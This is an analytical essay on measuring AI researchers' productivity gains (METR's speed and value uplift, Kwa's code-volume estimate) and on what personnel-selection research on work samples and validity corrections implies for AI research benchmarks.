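The formula requires the share of time before AI arrived, so it also matters when the laboratory measured the 60 per cent. Suppose that the figure comes from current timesheets and that the work has fixed proportions. Each hour now contains 0.6 hours of accelerated work, which used to take six hours, and 0.4 hours of unchanged work. The true gain is then 6.4-fold, nearly three times what the simple calculation gives.

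### Speed and value

When the mix of work changes, how much faster people work also differs from how much more they achieve. METR (2026) therefore separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, and under some simplifying assumptions it lies between the other two.

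In METR's example, an engineer used to write four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time a code change takes, and the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8/6, or 33 per cent. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 50 per cent.

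The uplift in value is at least 33 per cent, because with AI the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, but preferred the new mix. It is at most 50 per cent, because before AI the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in a day but preferred the old one, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds of the new one. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, the uplift is 41 per cent. These bounds assume that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, and that people choose their tasks well. METR warns that the order of these figures can reverse when people misjudge how much AI helps them.

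The gap widens as AI becomes more powerful. In a second example, where AI makes code changes five times faster, the three uplifts are 67, 124 and 200 per cent. The extreme case is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", one that people take on only because AI has made it quick. In *Formal Uplift* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, both METR researchers, report that one of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would have taken months now took minutes, but the researcher had hardly built any before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much. On such tasks, the time saved can be any number of times greater than the value gained.

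This problem affects several attempts to measure productivity. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding-agent sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI, and found savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. The staff chose this work with AI available, so these are uplifts on new tasks and probably overstate the gain in value. Controlled experiments don't fully avoid the problem, because some developers in a later study told METR (2026) that they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents.

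In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked technical workers separately about how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. Between February and April, 349 people responded, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. To measure value, METR asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question, and 3 times for speed. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

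METR expected a difference between speed and value in this direction, but was surprised that it wasn't larger. The estimates themselves are less trustworthy than the difference between them. METR recruited mainly through GitHub, university directories and its own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part. METR's own employees, who know best how badly developers have misjudged their gains, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

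METR advises laboratories to ask managers or productivity researchers about value instead of speed. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold "productivity uplift", it was unclear what they meant by the term. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, that the company would be just as well off with no AI help if all its technical employees worked four hours for every hour they work now. That would be an enormous gain, and many people who answered "four times" may have meant something much smaller.

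### Does eight times as much code mean twice the research?

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out a gain in value from a figure that Anthropic had published. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from these premises:

- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.
- A line of code is worth as much as it was then.
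- Researchers spent half their time coding before AI.
- AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work.
- Researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done.

If the elasticity between coding and other work is 1, research output per person rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Nobody knows the true elasticity, but the answer hardly depends on it:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
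|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers want little extra code, so an eightfold increase implies that coding has become extremely fast and freed a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers move most of their time into coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects almost cancel when output has grown by a factor of about e², or 7.4, and Anthropic's eightfold figure happens to be close to that.

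Kwa's result is higher than the simple bottleneck calculation allows. If coding took half the time and the mix of work were fixed, even instant coding could only double research output and the amount of code. Kwa infers from the eightfold increase in code that the mix isn't fixed. One reader, commenting on *Because 8 ≈ e²*, pointed out that someone convinced that code is a poor substitute for other research work could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing more code than they should. The same reader thought that most of the new code was for products and that staff have a reason to write a lot of it because it is easy to count. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code.

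The share of researchers' time spent coding also matters more than Kwa's fixed figure of one half suggests. At an elasticity of 1, the gain exceeds a factor of two only if that share was more than a third, because 8^(1/3) = 2.

The most serious doubt is about how much a line of code is worth. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's simple model takes the square root of the increase in useful code, so an increase below fourfold gives less than a doubling of productivity. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83 and a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Nate Rush, also of METR, thinks the real increase may be about 2.5 times once long-winded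 and nearly worthless code are excluded, which gives a gain of 1.6 in the simple model.

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the rise in Anthropic's output per person from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, because the rise took place within two quarters when AI already wrote most of the code. This is a good answer to the concern about length, but it doesn't show that the extra code was useful. Kwa's own examples of barely useful code at METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. A developer in the comments reported testing many more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

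Kwa's central estimate is that researcher productivity has risen about 2.5 times. A gain of at least 1.5 times seems well supported, but whether it exceeds two depends on an adjustment for code quality that only Anthropic has the data to make. The estimate also doesn't measure the pace of model improvement. For that, Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress grows with researcher speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, a researcher gain of 2.83 times speeds up progress by 1.77 times, and doubling the pace would take a gain of about 3.5 times.

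### Which outcomes could validate a test?

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They designed the metrics for monitoring, so the right-hand column below gives a separate judgement of how well each would serve as a criterion for research benchmarks.

| Metric | Possible use as a criterion |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | None, since these are the predictor |
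| Test results of people, AI and mixed teams | Weak, since the tasks are still test tasks |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Pace of model improvement |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Value produced, with careful wording |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Use of AI in planning |
| Researchers' time by activity | Which work AI has taken over |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Quality of completed tasks |
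| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Weak, since hiring has many causes |
| Computing power by activity | Extent of AI use inside the company |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Weak, since chip prices and large training runs also affect it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Weak, since practice may differ from policy |
| Oversight tests, misalignment tests, attempts by AI to subvert research | None, since they concern safety |

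The computing power needed to reach a fixed score is the measure closest to the outcome forecasters care about. If a company needs half as much computing power as last year to train a model to the same level, its methods have become twice as efficient. But Chan and colleagues caution that better data or larger training runs may be responsible, and that reaching a given level with less computing power doesn't raise the highest level anyone can reach. The measure also requires a benchmark to define the fixed score. If that is the benchmark under examination, it is being tested partly against itself. And since the measure yields only about one figure per company per year, finding a meaningful correlation would take a long time.

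Defects and time use are less direct measures of the final outcome, but they are much easier to relate to test scores. A laboratory could record how much of each model's work passes review and how many hours staff spend correcting it. Within a year or two, it would have data on many models and several kinds of work, and could check whether models with higher benchmark scores need less correction. It would have to keep the standard of review constant. It would also have to give the models comparable tasks, because staff tend to give better models harder work.

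Headcount is a poor criterion because it may rise as automation advances. While AI still needs human direction, it may make each researcher more valuable, so companies may hire more people.

SIOP recommends using several criteria together. One reason to do so in AI research is that automation metrics may not track how fast models improve. Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory that has automated nearly everything except setting the research direction. Most metrics would show extensive automation, but models might not be improving any faster. If AI then set the direction too, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

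## Work samples and job knowledge tests in personnel selection

Employers also have to predict from a short test how well somebody will do a long and varied job. Psychologists have compared scores on such tests with job performance since the first decade of the twentieth century, so there is far more evidence about their validity than about that of AI benchmarks. Two kinds of test work much like a research benchmark. In a work sample test, the candidate performs a piece of the job under standard conditions. A job knowledge test is usually written and covers the facts and procedures that the job requires. For about two decades the standard estimate of the validity coefficient of work samples was 0.54, the highest of any selection method, but the best current estimate is 0.33.

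### Signs and samples

The argument for work samples goes back to a 1968 paper by the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell, who thought that employers relied too heavily on signs. A sign is evidence of a trait, such as intelligence or mechanical aptitude, that the employer thinks the job needs. A sample is a piece of the behaviour that makes up the job. A factory hiring a mechanic could get a sign from an intelligence test, or a sample by asking applicants to repair a broken gearbox. Goodenough had already distinguished signs from samples in 1950, according to Cronbach and Meehl (1955).

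Smith's *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (1991) describes Wernimont and Campbell's approach as a model of consistency, in which past performance is the best predictor of future performance. Wernimont and Campbell advised employers to look first for examples of the required behaviour in an applicant's work history, and to use a work sample or simulation if they found none.

An employer who relies on a sign has to know which traits the job needs and whether the test measures them. A sample avoids both steps, but the employer still has to assume that the sampled piece represents the rest of the job and that people work as well on an ordinary day as they do in a test.

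Smith mentions that work samples may also predict well simply because they identify people with more experience, who don't necessarily have more aptitude. Another possible reason is that candidates try harder on a test that looks like the job, especially if they want that job.

### Two kinds of test

Smith describes a typical work sample, which Campion developed in 1972 for maintenance mechanics at a food processing company. Each mechanic had to install pulleys and belts, take apart and repair a gearbox, install and align a motor, and press a bushing into a sprocket and ream it to fit a shaft. Campion divided each task into steps. The mechanics also took several written tests of mechanical comprehension and general ability. Scores on the work sample correlated with supervisors' ratings of the mechanics' use of tools, accuracy and overall mechanical ability. None of the written tests correlated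 with any of the ratings to a statistically significant degree.

The US Army's job knowledge tests of the 1980s consisted of multiple-choice questions on 30 tasks for each occupation. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), most questions dealt with what a soldier would notice, decide and do during a task. Such tests are cheap to run, but the right answer is always on the page, which seldom happens at work, and good readers have an advantage even if the job involves little reading.

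Both kinds of test suit only candidates who already know the job. The armed forces couldn't use them to choose recruits, for instance, because they train their own electricians and mechanics.

A study of sewing machine operators shows why it is risky to assume, as psychologists often have, that a well-chosen work sample must be valid because it consists of the job. Inskeep (1971), whose results Smith reports, gave operators three timed tasks modelled on shirt-making: aligning pieces of cloth in clips, threading needles, and sewing along a pattern on a slowed-down machine. The tasks were almost identical to parts of the job, but their correlations with the operators' piece-rate earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08, which are indistinguishable from zero. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance, but Inskeep offered no explanation.

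### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Reviews of selection methods usually rely on corrected correlations rather than the observed ones, and the corrections can be as large as the differences in correlation between types of test.

One correction allows for error in the criterion. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. Their disagreement lowers the correlation with any test, however good the test is. If r is the observed correlation and r_yy is the reliability of the ratings, meaning the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people, then

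corrected r = r / √r_yy

For example, the average observed correlation for work samples is 0.26. If ratings by one supervisor have a reliability of 0.60, a common estimate, the corrected correlation is 0.26 / √0.60, or about 0.34. The corrected value estimates how well the test would predict performance if supervisors rated performance without error.

A less reliable criterion produces a larger correction. The average reliability of ratings for managers is only 0.46, and using that figure would correct the same 0.26 to 0.38. A cautious researcher with two estimates of reliability should therefore use the higher one.

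Researchers measuring a test's usefulness don't make the same correction for errors in the test itself. The National Research Council explains that an employer has to use actual scores, errors included, so correcting for them would exaggerate how accurate the employer's decisions are.

### Correcting for range restriction

The other correction allows for the people missing from the data. An employer can measure the performance only of people it has hired. If it hired those with the highest scores, the remaining scores lie close together, and the correlation is lower than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. Let U be the standard deviation of the test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the employees in the study. The usual formula is then

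corrected r = U·r / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

Suppose r is 0.30 after the correction for unreliability, and the standard deviation is 15 points among applicants and 10 among employees. U, the ratio of the two standard deviations, is then 1.5, and the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √(1 + 0.09 × 1.25), or about 0.43. If U were only 1.1, the result would be 0.33. The same test can therefore look mediocre or good depending on the value chosen for U.

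The correction for unreliability has to come first, because researchers normally estimate the reliability of the ratings among employees, whose range is already restricted.

This formula (Thorndike's Case II) is strictly valid only if the employer chose people on the test score alone, which hardly any employer does. Case III handles selection on other information, but it requires the correlations between that information, the test and job performance, which researchers rarely have. A newer formula, Case IV, needs only U. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that it assumes, with no way to check, that whatever the employer did select on has no further connection with performance once the test is taken into account.

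### How the estimates fell

The validity of 0.54 for work samples comes from Hunter and Hunter's 1984 meta-analysis, which averaged the results of many studies. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) repeated the figure in a comparison of 19 selection methods that became the standard reference. Work samples ranked first, ahead of general mental ability, as measured by intelligence tests (0.51), and job knowledge tests (0.48).

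Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, found many problems in the older literature. Hunter and Hunter left no record of the studies behind their average. An influential 1974 review counted written knowledge tests as work samples, along with tests in which candidates only say what they would do. Some studies compared only the best and worst thirds of people. In others, the person who rated the employees' performance knew their test scores or had given them the test.

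Leaving out the middle third has the opposite effect to range restriction. If scores follow a normal distribution, it increases their standard deviation by about 21 per cent, so by the formula above a true correlation of 0.33 appears as 0.39. Contaminated ratings seem to inflate correlations much more. Roth and colleagues found six coefficients from studies in which the rater knew the scores or gave the test, and these coefficients averaged 0.69.

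The studies without these faults had an average observed correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable ratings. The corrected average was somewhat lower for studies published after 1982 (0.31) than for earlier ones (0.40). Correlations were about the same whether job performance was rated by supervisors or measured objectively, for example by output. Only one coefficient came from job applicants and the rest came from people already in the job, so there is very little direct evidence that work samples predict how applicants will later perform.

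In 2022 Sackett and three colleagues published new estimates for most selection methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the changes for practitioners, and HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* lists several of the new figures.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
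| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Four of the five best predictors in the new ranking are specific to the job: structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples and biographical questionnaires scored against performance data. Sackett and colleagues see this as support for samples over signs. The support is weaker for work samples, in which people do the actual work. Their estimated validity is only 0.02 higher than that of general ability tests, and it is now lower than that of written job knowledge tests.

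The estimate for general ability has since fallen further. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett and others combined 153 samples from this century, with a total of 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after corrections. One possible reason is that the older data came mainly from manufacturing, where performance meant the quantity and quality of a person's output. Employers now also value teamwork and helping colleagues, which depend less on ability.

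### The dispute over corrections

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula for range restriction but object to the values of U that earlier researchers put into it. To calculate U, researchers need scores from applicants, which they have only in predictive studies, where they test people before hiring and measure performance later. About 80 per cent of the studies in the older meta-analyses were concurrent, meaning that researchers gave the test to people who already had the job. Researchers usually applied the average U from the predictive studies to all the studies, including the concurrent ones.

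In a concurrent study, the employer has almost never used the test in hiring, so hiring restricted the range of test scores only indirectly. Suppose a firm hired the best 10 per cent of its applicants on interviews and references, and its opinion of applicants correlated 0.5 with a test it gave years later. Under normality, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is still 89 per cent of that for all applicants, so U is about 1.12. A correlation of 0.7 would be needed to raise U to 1.3, and Sackett and colleagues regard 0.5 as roughly the upper limit in practice. They recommend that researchers who don't know U make no correction and accept that the result is probably a little too low.

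Cucina and Hayes (2023) defend the older estimates in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. They note that the 0.51 estimate for general ability came from a test that state employment offices used to advise unemployed people on careers. Those people could have entered almost any occupation, so it made sense to compare employees in one job with the whole workforce. This is a reasonable defence of using 0.51 for careers advice, but a weaker one for an employer choosing among its own applicants. Cucina and Hayes accept that validities may be lower in that setting when supervisors' ratings are the criterion.

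Their other statistical argument is harder to answer. A large review from 1980 found average observed correlations of 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. If range restriction were much more severe in predictive studies, those studies should have found clearly lower correlations. In reply to similar criticism from Oh, Le and Roth, Sackett and colleagues show with calculations that strong restriction in concurrent studies is possible but needs conditions that can't have been typical. Applicants' scores for a large number of concurrent studies would settle the matter, but neither side has them.

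Other psychologists disagree with both camps or take firmer positions within them. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the use of standard deviations from concurrent studies as "wholly appropriate". *Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* rejects any practical use of corrected validities, arguing that employers face both measurement error and range restriction.

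The dispute changes little for work samples. Schmidt and Hunter state in their notes that no correction for range restriction had been possible for work samples or job knowledge tests, so the fall in estimated validity from 0.54 to 0.33 comes from better data, not from removing a correction. The 0.33 may be too low because it is also uncorrected, but even a U of 1.5 would raise it only to 0.46.

### What a correlation of 0.33 means

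Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The correlation of 0.33 between work sample scores and job performance squares to 0.11, so the scores account for about 11 per cent of the variation in performance.

Another way to read the figure is to ask how often somebody who scores in the top half of the test is also in the top half at work. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the probability is

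P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. A useless test would give 50 per cent.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variation accounted for | Chance that an above-median scorer is an above-median performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | General ability, recent studies | 5% | 57% |
| 0.33 | Work samples, current estimate | 11% | 61% |
| 0.40 | Job knowledge, current estimate | 16% | 63% |
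| 0.54 | Work samples, older estimate | 29% | 68% |

An employer who hires a candidate who scored above the median on a work sample will therefore get a below-median performer about four times in ten. Even if the old estimate of 0.54 were correct, this would happen nearly one time in three.

A correlation of this size is more informative about people with very high or very low scores than about those in the middle. The National Research Council illustrates this with invented data on 400 people, in which the correlation between test scores and performance is 0.40. In these data, 47 per cent of people with low scores perform unacceptably, compared with 2 per cent of those with high scores.

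A validity of 0.33 is also worth a lot to an employer who hires many people. Schmidt and Hunter's formula gives the average gain in output per person, compared with hiring at random. It multiplies the validity by the standard deviation of output and by the average test score of those hired, measured in standard deviations above the applicants' mean. In professional and managerial jobs, the standard deviation of output is about 48 per cent of average output. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of its applicants, their average score is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is then 0.33 × 48 × 0.8, or about 13 per cent more output. The older validity estimate of 0.54 would give 21 per cent. Both figures are averages over many hires, so an employer who fills a single post can't count on either.

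Employers also cannot assume that a selection method will have the published average validity in their own workplace. Sackett and colleagues give the example of structured interviews, whose validity averages 0.42 but ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80 per cent of settings. This spread partly reflects differences in how carefully employers design the interviews and in what they count as good performance.

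### When the hands-on test is the criterion

Third, Cucina and Hayes argue that supervisors' ratings are the wrong standard. They rely partly on research by the US armed forces, which unusually used work samples as the measure of job performance that other tests had to predict.

Because the military had scaled its entrance test wrongly, close to half of the people it recruited from 1976 to 1980 had scores between the 10th and 30th percentiles, while officials believed that 20 per cent did. Congress began to doubt whether the test was useful. To find out, the armed forces set up the Job Performance Measurement Project, which had cost almost $28 million by September 1989.

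Its hands-on tests covered 28 occupations. Each test had about 15 tasks and took four to eight hours, and a trained observer marked every step pass or fail. Sailors who ran ships' engines took their test in the engine room. In one task, an alarm signalled a loss of oil pressure, and the sailor had to check the pumps and gauges, find the cause, deal with it and report to a supervisor.

Even with this budget, the tests covered only part of each job. The Army began with about 800 tasks per occupation. Experts removed outdated tasks and those that new soldiers seldom performed, and researchers then cut a list of 150 to 30, of which 15 were suitable for hands-on testing. According to the National Research Council, some tasks across the armed forces were too expensive or dangerous to test, and test developers shortened others that would have taken too long. They replaced leading a platoon through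 enemy territory with an exercise using chips on a model landscape.

The weights given to the tasks also influenced what the test measured. Among Marine riflemen, the aptitude score used to assign them to the infantry correlated 0.51 with scores for finding their way across country, but only 0.13 with scores for live rifle fire. If the designers had given more weight to navigation, the aptitude test would have looked like a better predictor of the same riflemen's performance. They sensibly based the weights on expert opinion of each task's importance, but a different panel might have chosen weights that made the aptitude test look better or worse.

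The project compared several other measures with the hands-on tests, including these four:

| Measure | Occupations | Observed correlation with the hands-on test |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do a task | Three in the Air Force | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written job knowledge test | Army, Marine Corps and Navy | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Entrance test (the part that measures general ability) | 23 in all four services | 0.10 to 0.49, median 0.26 |
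| Job-specific performance ratings | Nine in the Army | 0.18 to 0.28 |

Correcting for range restriction raises the median correlation for the entrance test to 0.38, which was high enough to reassure the military. Recruits in the highest-scoring group on the entrance test did slightly better in their first year than the lowest-scoring group did after more than three years in the job.

The Air Force's interviews, in which people explained and acted out how they would do a task with the equipment at hand, had the highest correlations with the hands-on results. Written job knowledge tests came fairly close and were much cheaper than hands-on tests, but they don't measure quite the same thing. For the engine-room sailors, the correlation between the written and hands-on tests was 0.43, and it rises only to 0.55 after correction for measurement error in both. The entrance test, also written, predicted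 job knowledge better than it predicted hands-on performance in all 13 occupations that allowed the comparison. Part of the agreement between two written tests probably comes from their shared format.

The low correlations with ratings matter most for understanding what a work sample measures. The project's designers chose to measure what soldiers can do without measuring what they will do, which depends on motivation. Sackett and colleagues regard the hands-on tests as measures of maximum performance, the level people reach when they try as hard as they can, because most soldiers make an effort for a few hours under observation. Ratings reflect months of ordinary work, including effort, leadership and discipline. In the Army's data, personality and interest questionnaires helped predict those qualities but added little to predictions of technical skill.

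Cucina and Hayes doubt that the hands-on tests captured only maximum performance. Soldiers often knew that the results were for research and may not have tried their hardest. Personality scores also predicted the Army's two measures of technical proficiency better than they predicted ratings (0.26 and 0.25 against 0.18), which suggests that motivation affected those measures. But both measures combined hands-on tests with written tests and ratings, so the result is weak evidence about the hands-on tests alone.

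Their stronger point is that supervisors' ratings are a poor standard. Supervisors see only some of their staff's work, and their opinions depend partly on whom they like. In data that Cucina and Hayes reanalysed, general ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests and only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, both corrected for unreliability. An employer who cares mainly about technical skill could reasonably prefer the first figure.

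However, error in the ratings can't explain the whole gap between the two criteria. Cucina and Hayes report an average correlation of 0.20 between work simulations and supervisors' ratings, or 0.35 after correction for measurement error and range restriction. Two error-free measures of the same thing would correlate perfectly. A work sample is therefore good evidence that somebody can do the tasks in it, but only moderate evidence of how a supervisor will rate their job performance.

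A work sample's value may also fade as the job changes. Smith describes a 1975 study in which Siegel and Bergman taught six parts of a naval mechanic's job to 99 recruits who had failed the written test for the Navy's school. Each lesson took 15 to 30 minutes and ended with a practical test. Nine months later, the practical tests predicted performance on five of seven job tasks better than the Navy's written tests did. After 18 months, the written tests predicted six of the seven and the practical tests predicted none. Siegel and Bergman concluded that specific skills help people to start a job, while continued success depends more on general verbal and conceptual ability. Only 34 of the recruits were available for testing at 18 months, and other psychologists criticised the statistics. But Siegel repeated the study in 1983 with more recruits and more occupations, measuring performance by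 commanding officers' ratings, and the practical tests again predicted performance better at nine months than at 18.

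## Whether findings about human applicants apply to AI agents

Research on hiring suggests that work samples predict how well people do a job. Contrived research tasks are work samples of AI research, so one could argue that they should predict how useful an agent will be in a laboratory.

Work samples, which test people on part of a job, predict job performance, although the best current estimate of the correlation is only 0.33. It is less clear whether contrived research tasks are work samples. Speeding up a training script is part of a research engineer's job, but building a language model without division isn't part of anyone's, and few tasks sample what research scientists do. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that whatever makes work samples predictive in people is present in language models too.

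Psychologists are careful even about applying findings from one workplace to another, a practice they call validity generalization. In *Test Development and Use*, Cascio and Aguinis (2005) advise employers who do this to show that the jobs and settings are similar. In *Bernard v. Gulf Oil* (1989), an American court refused to treat tests' validity for two positions as evidence of their validity for other jobs in the same company, because nobody had analysed those jobs.

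The same score can also predict different results for different groups of people. Smith describes a 1975 study of newly hired black, Spanish-surnamed and white clerical workers. The lines relating test scores to work sample results for each group had similar slopes but different heights. Language models differ from people far more than people differ from one another, so a line fitted to people may not fit models.

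### Fidelity

Critics often object that contrived tasks look nothing like laboratory work. Fidelity, which is how closely a test reproduces the materials, conditions and demands of the job, does seem to improve prediction, but by less than one might expect. Robertson and Kandola, whose 1982 review Smith summarises, sorted 60 work sample tests into four types:

| Type of test | Number of coefficients | Median validity |
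|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 78 | 0.39 |
| Questions about job-related information | 27 | 0.40 |
| Individual decisions about work situations | 53 | 0.28 |
| Group discussions | 27 | 0.34 |

The individual decision tests are the closest of these to modern situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask candidates how they would respond. The answers predict something about candidates' work even though the test doesn't require them to operate a machine or meet a customer. When Robertson and Kandola looked only at job performance, excluding training results, physical tasks were clearly the best predictors. Of the coefficients for physical tasks, 69 per cent reached 0.40, compared with 27 per cent for both job-related information and individual decisions.

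A test can predict well without resembling the job. In a 1982 study of steelworkers, Arnold and colleagues measured arm strength with a dynamometer, which measures force. Across three sites, the readings had an average correlation of 0.84 with scores on a work sample that drew on duties such as shovelling slag and carrying jackhammers. The test worked because those duties need strong arms. Similarly, the RE-Bench task that bans division could still predict research performance if success depends on an ability that research also needs, such as recognising unstable training. Resemblance doesn't guarantee prediction either, since Inskeep's sewing tests closely copied the job and predicted nothing.

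However, Arnold and colleagues compared one test with another. Robertson and Kandola also found very high correlations when the criterion was a work sample, including a median of 0.75 for individual decision tests. They warned that such a correlation may show only that two similar tests agree, and that someone must still establish how either relates to the job. The same caution applies when one AI benchmark closely predicts another.

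### Maximum and typical performance

Most selection tests, like the military's hands-on tests, measure maximum performance, while supervisors' ratings reflect typical performance. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli listed the conditions that produce maximum performance: people know someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to try their hardest, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. Typical performance is how they perform without these conditions.

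Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared how supermarket cashiers worked when they knew somebody was monitoring them with how they worked when they didn't know. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that the two measures correlated only slightly. The average correlation across later studies is higher, at about 0.42, but still far from 1. Cascio and Aguinis suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why selection methods rarely have a validity above about 0.50.

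The usual explanation is motivation. In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007), 138 people looked up product prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Eight others gave up because the task was so tedious. Participants tried harder under maximum performance conditions, and their results then depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill.

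Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Business students rated one another's teamwork over a term and during one five-day period of maximum performance. Ability predicted both ratings, but motivation predicted only the rating for the whole term. The motivation measures covered only 79 of the 167 students, partly because the attacks of 11 September 2001 interrupted the interviews.

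This gap may be smaller for agents, which would make benchmarks more trustworthy than human work samples in one respect. An agent doesn't get bored after months on the job or work harder when a manager is watching. An employer also can't keep an employee in test conditions for a year, but a laboratory can run the same model with the same settings the evaluator used.

But agents also have a version of typical performance, which depends mostly on the people who use them. Evaluators write precise instructions, choose suitable tools, and often let an agent try several times and keep the best result. A busy researcher may write two vague lines and accept the first answer. The resulting difference in performance probably varies from model to model, because some models handle vague instructions better. If so, a test under ideal conditions can misrank models for everyday use. An evaluator could easily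 check this by giving every model the same tasks twice, once with the official instructions and once with requests in staff members' own words.

### Training for the test

Applicants coached for a test are the closest human equivalent of models trained on benchmark-like tasks. Coaching does not harm a test's validity if it improves applicants' work as much as their scores. It becomes a problem when some applicants get far more coaching than others and what they learn helps only on the test.

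Some employers teach applicants before testing them. In a trainability test, an instructor demonstrates a task, the applicant asks questions and then does the task alone, and the instructor scores the result. Robertson and Downs reviewed 24 validity coefficients for such tests, mostly for predicting success in training. According to Smith, 20 were statistically significant and 10 were above 0.50. A telephone company used a much longer version, a course of 40 to 60 hours that predicted how quickly trainees would finish a six-month course on electronic switching.

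In these cases everyone received the same lesson, whereas AI developers decide for themselves how much to train a model on tasks like a benchmark's, and outsiders usually can't tell how much they did. Developers can also train a model on far more practice tasks than any applicant could attempt. So even without any cheating, two models with equal scores may differ a good deal in how well they handle work that looks unlike the test.

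The defence of such training is that laboratories want agents that can do research engineering, so they have good reason to train them on it. A high score may then reflect a useful skill that the laboratory built on purpose. This is plausible for tasks such as writing kernels, where the test and the job require similar skills. It is less plausible for a task with an artificial prohibition, because learning to get round the ban has little use elsewhere. Evaluators can test the defence by writing new tasks that need the same skill in a different form. If a model's lead disappears on these, its training was probably too narrow.

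### Skills that come together in people

A work sample for mechanics doesn't check whether applicants can remember an instruction until the afternoon, or whether they would ask for help before taking apart the wrong machine. Employers can leave these out because nearly everyone who can repair a gearbox can also do both. A work sample's validity therefore depends partly on facts about people that the test doesn't measure.

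In the 1989 case *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box Co.*, the company's expert witness argued that a test of general intelligence is always a valid predictor of job performance. Cascio and Aguinis recount that the expert couldn't defend this view when asked about an imaginary applicant for a firefighter's job who had the highest score and was confined to a wheelchair. An intelligence test can help a fire service choose among applicants only if the service knows from some other source that they can climb a ladder.

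Language models can have combinations of strengths and weaknesses that are rare in people. For example, they have much shorter time horizons for vision-based computer use than for software. A person who can debug a training run for hours can almost always use a website too, so no employer would think to test both. But an evaluator who tests only an AI agent's debugging could miss a weakness that makes the agent useless for part of the job.

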